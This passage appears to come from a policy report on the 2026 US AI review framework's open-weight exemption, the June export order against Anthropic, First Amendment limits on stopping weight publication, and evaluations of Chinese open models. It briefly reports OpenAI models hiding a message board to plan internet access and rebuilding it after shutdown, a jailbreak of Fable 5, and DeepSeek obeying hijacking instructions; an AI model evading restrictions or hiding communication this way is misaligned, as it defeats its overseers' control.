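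The phrase "state-of-the-art" creates another gap. Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define it, and Ramkumar's sources said developers and the White House might interpret it differently. They expected it to cover the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but possibly nothing from Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. Some closed developers may therefore face no more review than open ones.

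The phrase also sets a standard that rises whenever a leading laboratory releases a better model, whereas a slower developer would eventually reach a fixed threshold of cyber capability. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap persists, an open-weight model could match today's most dangerous closed model next spring and still not count as state-of-the-art, because closed laboratories would have released better ones by then. Removing the exemption would do little to bring such a model under review unless officials also replaced the moving standard with a fixed one.

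### Why the White House exempted open models

The administration has published no explanation for the exemption, so the reasons given here come from reporters and their sources. Ramkumar presents it as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, suggests that the White House may want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. That goal would be consistent with the 2025 Action Plan.

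The framework depends on voluntary cooperation, which the US government can hardly expect from Chinese laboratories. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If officials expected to review only American open models, they may also have worried about delaying them while Chinese competitors released theirs without review.

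A simpler possibility is that officials thought no American open model was dangerous enough yet to need a review. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American press accounts, noted that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

This last reason explains why the White House wasn't worried, but not why it needed an exemption, since a model below the threshold would be outside the framework anyway. The exemption matters only for open models powerful enough to meet the threshold, which are also the models the government would most want to see. It does give some reassurance to small developers, who may not know whether their models are near the classified threshold and, with a blanket exemption, don't have to ask.

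### Objections to the exemption

The safety objection is that nobody can recall published weights, so early government testing matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, yet the framework provides it only for the closed one. Defenders can answer that a one-month delay hurts a company competing with free Chinese models, and that attackers could use those models anyway. That answer is weaker if the American model is well ahead of the free ones.

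Some administration officials feared a double standard, according to a WIRED report of August 12 relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). If only closed models could get a form of official approval, business customers might avoid open ones, even cheaper ones. A policy meant to help American open models could then discourage companies from building them. The same officials recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could also hold developers back.

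The framework's secrecy adds to the problem for open developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on September 9 that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller laboratories had complained in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. A startup that plans to publish its weights cannot read the exemption it is relying on, or tell whether it would lose the exemption by first offering the model through its own servers, as in a staged release.

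Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a published list of test attacks would help both attackers and developers who wanted to score just below the threshold. It is much harder to see why they need to hide the definition of a covered model or the length of the review, and the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed the range of models covered among the things outsiders did not know.

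### The plan to include open models

Officials treated the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies that they were considering covering open-weight models too, according to *SCOOP*, Mitchell's (2026) report for the Daily Signal.

Eight days later, WIRED cited sources who said the White House would almost certainly revise the framework. One official expected it to cover open models within the next few months. It would apply to an open model once the model matched the "frontier" capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The official said testing would remain voluntary, largely because Trump believed that formal regulation would help China catch up. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) also described the plan as an extension of the voluntary framework.

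The report links the change of mind to the speed of AI progress. The White House had hoped to settle the matter with a single executive action, but kept having to update its guidelines as models improved. OpenAI had recently disclosed that during testing in May and June, a group of its models used a secret message board to discuss ways of getting internet access. After staff shut the board down, the models built another in late July and got past their restrictions again. Other parts of the government were also pressing for fuller arrangements with the leading labs because they found the framework too vague.

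Comparing open models with Mythos and GPT-5.6 would keep the standard from moving, because those models' abilities are fixed. It also gives a rough date for when the revision would begin to matter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if the leading open models trail by four to seven months, they would match its cyber capability between August and November 2026. For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed in late June, the same calculation gives late October 2026 to late January 2027. These estimates are for the best open models from any country, and American ones may take longer.

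There seems to have been no public report by early December 2026 that the White House had made the change. The official's "next few months" may not have ended by then. Officials may also have changed the framework without telling outsiders, since they have never published the original. On the public evidence, the exemption still stands, and a developer planning an American open release in December has no public rule to consult.

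### Whether closed developers can really refuse

Several critics argue that closed developers have no real choice about being tested, even though the test is officially voluntary. If the critics are right, exempting open models is a much larger privilege than it sounds.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He points to the export order against Anthropic on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to the public but released it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.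 Conner concludes that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that every other developer would draw the same lesson.

People with different politics reached this view early. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), risk analysts at Stratfor likewise described OpenAI as acting under pressure. Industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, especially if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards.

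The White House rejects this account. An official told Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence of pressure, because the company changed a launch it had already planned and was open about the reason. But the delay was modest. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview, less than half the 30 days in the order. The government's role in choosing the partners is also uncertain. Stratfor describes them as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with officials.

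Another OpenAI release that month fits less well with the idea of a licensing system. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no clear explanation for why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic could not. A licensing authority with a consistent standard for cyber capability would probably have treated the two models alike. Conner would reply that inconsistency is part of his complaint, since a government that decides case by case and in secret can favour its friends. His hypothetical example is an administration that grants early access to one political party's national committee and not to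 the other's.

The June events also happened before the framework existed, so they are weak evidence of how officials apply it. In September, the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to put new models through American review before UK AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials were evidently treating American review as the normal first step for these companies. The request may also help explain why Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers earlier that month, although neither the company nor the government has confirmed a connection.

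The critics have not identified a developer that suffered for refusing the review. The nearest example is the export order against Anthropic, but the government acted on security fears about models already on the market, and Conner concedes that its action may have been legitimate. An approval requirement would make it unlawful to release a model without permission, and the executive order imposes no such requirement on closed American developers. However, officials will probably ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to take part in the review, and the companies know that the government has other powers and has used them.

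American open-weight developers face less of this pressure because officials have told the industry that they do not expect to test American open-weight models. But a developer that sells to the government would still find an informal request to wait just as hard to ignore.

The exemption also gives closed laboratories little reason to publish their best weights. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 delayed OpenAI's general sales by 13 days, whereas publishing the weights would have permanently allowed any competitor to sell the same model. The exemption mostly benefits companies, like Nvidia, that already had other reasons to publish.

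## The June 2026 export order and the legal limits on stopping publication

Anthropic had done roughly what the executive order asks of closed developers. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it gave the government a preview of its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to the model. No US agency had done this to a frontier AI model before. The export order took effect within hours because Anthropic still held the weights. It is much less clear that Commerce could stop a developer from publishing weights, because the export rules exclude published software and the First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid publication.

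### The directive and the shutdown

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

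BIS has sent such letters before, for instance to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security notes that the letters have typically concerned specific buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. It had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to the company's own non-citizen staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

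The two sides disagreed about how serious that problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

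Anthropic suggested in a public statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), that the order might have resulted from a "misunderstanding". The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a defined process.

Lutnick's letter gave another reason. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its legal basis strange. One of the two provisions Commerce cited covers military-intelligence work for particular governments, such as those of Russia, China and Venezuela,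 but Lutnick's order also applied to Canadians and Japanese. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, which lets the government set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, seems to fit the order better.

Commerce eased the controls in stages, first authorising release to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

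The repair suggests that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show that it justified a worldwide shutdown. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. He notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the government had shown it was willing to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". He thought this had undercut the administration's own programme for exporting American AI.

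### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law covers shipping a controlled machine abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an American firm shows secret chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as sending the designs to Brazil.

Someone who uses Fable 5 receives no such designs. The user sends a request, and Anthropic's computers run the model and return an answer, while the weights stay on those computers. Commerce therefore needed a theory under which giving someone access to a model counts as releasing the model itself.

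Harvard Law Review considers that theory a big stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release of technology, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Congress seems to have read the law similarly. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

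Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If that laborious extraction doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either. The comparison is good, though a judge might give more weight to distillation if it turned out to be cheap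 and common.

Commerce could also have tried to control the models' answers. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a detailed answer about building a controlled cyber tool might qualify. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate controlled technical information already, and that restricting weights would not solve this problem. This theory would avoid the difficulty over "release", since the user receives the answer. But it would support a ban on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled the models. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

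The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on June 23, arguing among other things that the models were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed most of what the company wanted a judge to undo. No court has therefore endorsed the theory that access is an export, even though a major product came off the market because of it.

### The exclusion for published software

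Export controls apply much more easily to weights than to access. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for these controls because they are "the actual technology item itself". A developer that sent secret weights to a laboratory in Shanghai would be exporting them in the ordinary sense, and Commerce could require a licence.

However, the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most software and technology that is already public. Under section 734.7, material counts as published when anyone can get it and is free to share it, and posting it on an open website is enough. Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, since requiring a licence for something that any foreigner can download would burden Americans without keeping the material from people abroad.

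The government could argue that a developer has not published its weights in the required sense if the licence forbids users to redistribute them or requires users to apply for a copy. A developer that posts weights under a permissive licence has a much stronger claim to have published them.

Commerce wrote this exclusion and can narrow it, as it already has for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun. Those files remain under export control even when somebody posts them online. Some encryption software is also subject to special rules, but there is no equivalent exception for model weights.

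In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS first put model weights on the export control list. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes the new category, 4E091, as covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporting them anywhere required a licence, with an exception for companies from 18 allied countries. BIS left out open-weight models because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time.

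It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above the computing threshold, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. BIS was trying to keep from foreigners only models more powerful than those they could already download. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this arrangement because it left most open development outside the controls that were meant to slow China. A developer would have needed a licence to send its most powerful model to one customer in India, but not to release an equally powerful model to the whole world. The rule made more sense as protection against the theft or diversion of weights that developers meant to keep secret. The exemption for open weights also made little difference at first, because Meta's largest open model was well below the computing threshold.

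The government did not enforce the control on closed weights, according to Tech Policy Press, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. So a year later Commerce had no listed category for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 and had to rely on a letter to one company.

The administration also opposed controlling open weights. In August 2025, after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. He said the administration had "changed course" and wanted America to export the best open models (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). He wrote this before Mythos, but the exemption in the August 2026 framework is consistent with that position.

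### Before the upload and after it

Timing matters a great deal in the case of Heron, the hypothetical model that users can prompt into writing attack code for hospital equipment. Suppose government testers find the flaw in February, but the developer still plans to publish the weights on March 1. On February 25, Commerce sends the developer an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person receives the weights.

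The developer can still use Heron on its own computers and give it to verified Americans. It can't put the file on a public website, because foreigners would download it. So a rule that officially restricts only exports would amount to a ban on open release. Just Security argues in an article on open-source AI that export controls would force developers to check every user's identity and so destroy "the core of open access". It adds that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

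The developer could reply that a letter can control only items subject to the export rules, and that posting Heron publicly takes it outside them. The government would answer that Heron is still unpublished on February 25, and that putting it where foreigners can download it is itself an export. The developer seems to have the better reading of the current rules, because when Commerce wanted to control gun files that people posted online, it wrote an express exception to the exclusion for published material. It would hardly have needed that exception if a letter could control the files. But Commerce could write a similar exception for weights, and clause 3(c) of the executive order would not prevent that.

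By March 2, the argument about Heron has little practical effect. The government could prosecute a developer that ignored a valid order, and the threat of prosecution might deter the next developer, but neither would stop the private copies already running.

Officials therefore have to know about a dangerous open release before it happens. A developer outside the voluntary framework does not have to tell them, so they may first learn of the model when its download page appears. By exempting open models, the framework also makes it harder to use the one legal power that might stop a release.

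Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, where a government can interrupt something that users or developers need.

The government can restrict access to computing power whether or not a model's weights are public. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that using advanced chips in such a data centre now requires a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending those chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that they will be diverted elsewhere.

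Controls on computing power work best against large projects. They can make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model or serve millions of customers. They do little to stop a criminal from running a model that is already published, since the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip.

The government can also restrict trade with particular companies. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected the Trump administration to add some Chinese technology firms to the Entity List, which makes it hard for suppliers to sell them American technology. A listing can hurt a developer's business and discourage future releases, but it does not remove a model the developer has already given away.

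The June directive did not affect Chinese weights. Lawfare pointed out that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the day after Lutnick sent the directive. China's government has the most direct legal power over such a release, and Uren reported that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

### Whether weights are speech

If Commerce tried to stop an American developer from publishing weights, the developer would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court would first have to decide whether that protection covers weights.

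In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the First Amendment generally does not protect the distribution of weights. He says that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. The size of the files supports his argument. At 3,000 characters a page, the file for the larger gpt-oss model would fill more than 20 million printed pages, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing.

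But people can't read the raw file of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects photographs because of what people see when a computer opens the file. The developer could argue that a language model is similar, because its weights produce text for people to read. An essay in Lawfare goes further and describes language models as models of expressive activity. It concludes that they have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves, which gets the strongest constitutional protection, though it describes this as contestable.

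Under this argument, the legal status of weights depends partly on the legal status of the text they produce. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons for protecting that text. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. For the second, Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court discussed social media companies' decisions about which posts to show.

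Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes the comparison. The article points out that everyone at OpenAI might disagree with ChatGPT's choice of favourite Beatle, so it is hard to call the answer a message from OpenAI. A newspaper editor, by contrast, at least knows what the paper has printed. The article accepts that weights may have some First Amendment protection and that a law regulating them could be unconstitutional.

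For open models, the right to receive information may be the stronger argument. A university group that wants to download and study weights has its own interest in receiving them, even if the developer isn't expressing anything by releasing them. This right might also help Americans who want a Chinese model. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

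### What the encryption cases decided

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the code online counted as exporting it because foreigners could access it there.

The engineer Philip Karn tested the rule with a cryptography textbook that had source code printed in it. The State Department let him export the book but not a disk containing the same code. In 1996, a federal judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not with the ideas on it.

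Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules restrained speech in advance without adequate safeguards. They stressed that their holding was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive.

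A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in the Bernstein case that code is speech, and people often cite the case for that point. But the full court withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and no final ruling followed.

A few months later the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley*, the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, but said courts must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. It sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the old licensing system was lawful.

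*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about copyright, not exports, but it shows how a court could accept a developer's argument about speech and still block publication. A hacker magazine had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order was aimed at what the program did.

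A developer could use these cases to argue that posting a technical file online can be protected speech, even when the file also does something dangerous. The government could answer that *Junger* and *Bernstein* involved source code that people wrote for other people to read. Weights come from an automated training process, and researchers are only beginning to work out what the individual numbers do. A model release often also includes source code and a technical paper, which would have a better claim to protection than the weights.

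### When the government can forbid publication in advance

Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate them. How much it must prove depends largely on what it is trying to prevent. If it restricts speech because of the message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. If it restricts a harmful function regardless of any message, as in *Corley*, an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably closely may be enough.

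A rule against publishing models that can break into hospital networks on their own seems to regulate function, while a rule against models that explain dangerous chemistry seems closer to regulating content. Many dangerous models have both abilities, so the outcome might depend on how the government worded its rule and which ability it tested.

A ban on publication is also a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, with some exceptions. The Supreme Court suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would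 surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Open weights meet the irreparable-damage part of Stewart's test unusually well, since nobody can recall them. The other parts are harder to prove, because the damage would depend on what unknown people later chose to do with the model, and the government would have to show that they could not already cause the same damage with other models. Anthropic replied to the June directive that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. The developer of an open model would have a strong defence if it could prove that other models already had the same capabilities.

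In 1979 a federal judge did block a publication on such grounds, ordering the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A lawsuit over model weights could end the same way if someone leaked or reposted the weights before it was decided.

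A licensing system also needs fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if it wanted to block a film. The Court later held that a licensing rule that applies regardless of content need not meet all these requirements, but must still have clear standards to limit officials' discretion.

The June directive would do badly on either test. Commerce issued it in secret and without warning, and published no standard that a developer could apply to its next model. The export control statute also exempts most such decisions from the law courts normally use to review agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. If Commerce sent a similar letter to stop a publication, a judge who thought weights were speech would probably object to the procedure before considering whether publication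 was dangerous.

People who disagree about AI regulation partly agree on how the First Amendment limits it. The Abundance Institute, which favours open models, told the government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits official power over the publication and use of these models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, set out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, so they have reason to want such restrictions to survive. They conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they also classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. These conclusions are hard to reconcile unless a restriction on release also affects protected material such as source code.

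Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections regardless. Clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would somewhat reduce the government's flexibility, but they would also give the system a much better chance of surviving a lawsuit and make it harder for officials to use a licence to punish a company they dislike.

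As of late October 2026, when Vagle wrote, no court had settled whether weights are speech, whether Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to stop a developer from making them public, or how dangerous a model would have to be to justify a prior restraint. A developer that received such a letter the day before a planned upload would have to delay the release while it sued or risk prosecution. Most companies would probably delay, so the government might stop a publication for some months even if it eventually lost.

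## Chinese open-weight models and testing after release

American officials can arguably delay an upload by an American company, but they had no such power over Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers examined K3 between those dates, which was unusually quick. CAISI has generally reported on Chinese open models weeks or months after people could download them.

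### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot offered K3 through servers before releasing the weights, so anyone could try the model before it could be copied. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due. According to Anzen Research, which audits models, the weights came out on July 27.

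The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and must build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests. But K3 never managed the most serious attack, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

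K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had also used to test Mythos. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

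Testers can evaluate a hosted model without its developer's agreement, so a staged release is useful even when the developer won't cooperate. But they get less access than a willing company would give them. The testers of K3 ran only some of their tests because of how it was hosted, and they had no version from the developer that didn't refuse requests.

Running K3 privately would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas the larger of the gpt-oss models needs one. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly stored in a four-bit format, so the weights would fill roughly 1.4 terabytes. This rules out most hobbyists, but not a state or a criminal group that can rent servers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it ran its own copy. In its tests,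 K3 did well on short technical tasks, including browser exploitation and certificate forgery, and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

### Why the American process does not reach these developers

The August framework covers closed American models, but extending it to open ones would not bring in Moonshot or Z.ai. Participation is voluntary, so companies need a reason to join. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that American companies take part because they want to stay in the government's "good graces", and added that "China doesn't care about that". A Chinese company would also have to hand over an unreleased model for a review in which the head of the NSA makes the main determination. Beijing seems very unlikely to allow this, even if the company were willing.

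Relations with Moonshot were especially bad. On July 22, the day before the test results came out, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also said it had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then raised the possibility of sanctions. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that these complaints concern fraudulent access and smuggled chips, which developers of closed models and customs officials could try to stop without restricting open weights.

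Distillation might let Chinese developers catch up faster once a closed model is on sale. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about three days in June and 15 in July before Moonshot launched K3, which leaves little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could still have used Fable late in training, or had access that nobody has described. Distillation from earlier Claude models is more plausible, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, expresses doubt that distillation is the main reason Chinese laboratories keep pace.

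This leaves many of the strongest open models outside the process. In September, Hedlin named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as leading Chinese examples.

### What China requires before release

Chinese developers face government review at home, though mainly of their models' output. China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those that other companies access through an API. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This group includes general chatbots, for which the system comes close to an approval requirement.

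A Chinese standards committee described the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A model could pass and still be very good at carrying out cyber attacks, because none of the 31 categories measures that ability.

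The measures have no separate procedure for publishing weights. They exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, which seems to cover a company that only uploads weights for others to download. Anyone who then uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China has to complete the filing. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all run public services in China, so their models normally have to be filed at some point, but the measures do not require this before the companies upload weights abroad.

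A Chinese open model may therefore have had a compulsory government review while an American closed model had only a voluntary one. The Chinese review offers little protection to foreign users, such as a hospital in Ohio or Leeds, because it concentrates on the model's refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove. The regulators also publish lists of the services that have filed, but no report on what each model can do.

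### CAISI's reports, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI needs no permission for this when the weights are public. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could not see the test questions.

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Days between |
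|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026; weights July 27 | July 23, 2026 (with UK AISI) | 7, or 4 before the weights |
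| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026; weights two weeks later | September 17, 2026 | 34, or about 20 after the weights |

CAISI has become much faster, but K3 is the only model in the table on which it reported before the weights were out. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published nine days later. Officials may have seen other results early too. (CAISI's date for the release of GLM-5.2 is a few days later than the one Lawfare gives, which would add to the delay.)

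The first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material it was working on, an attack known as agent hijacking. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

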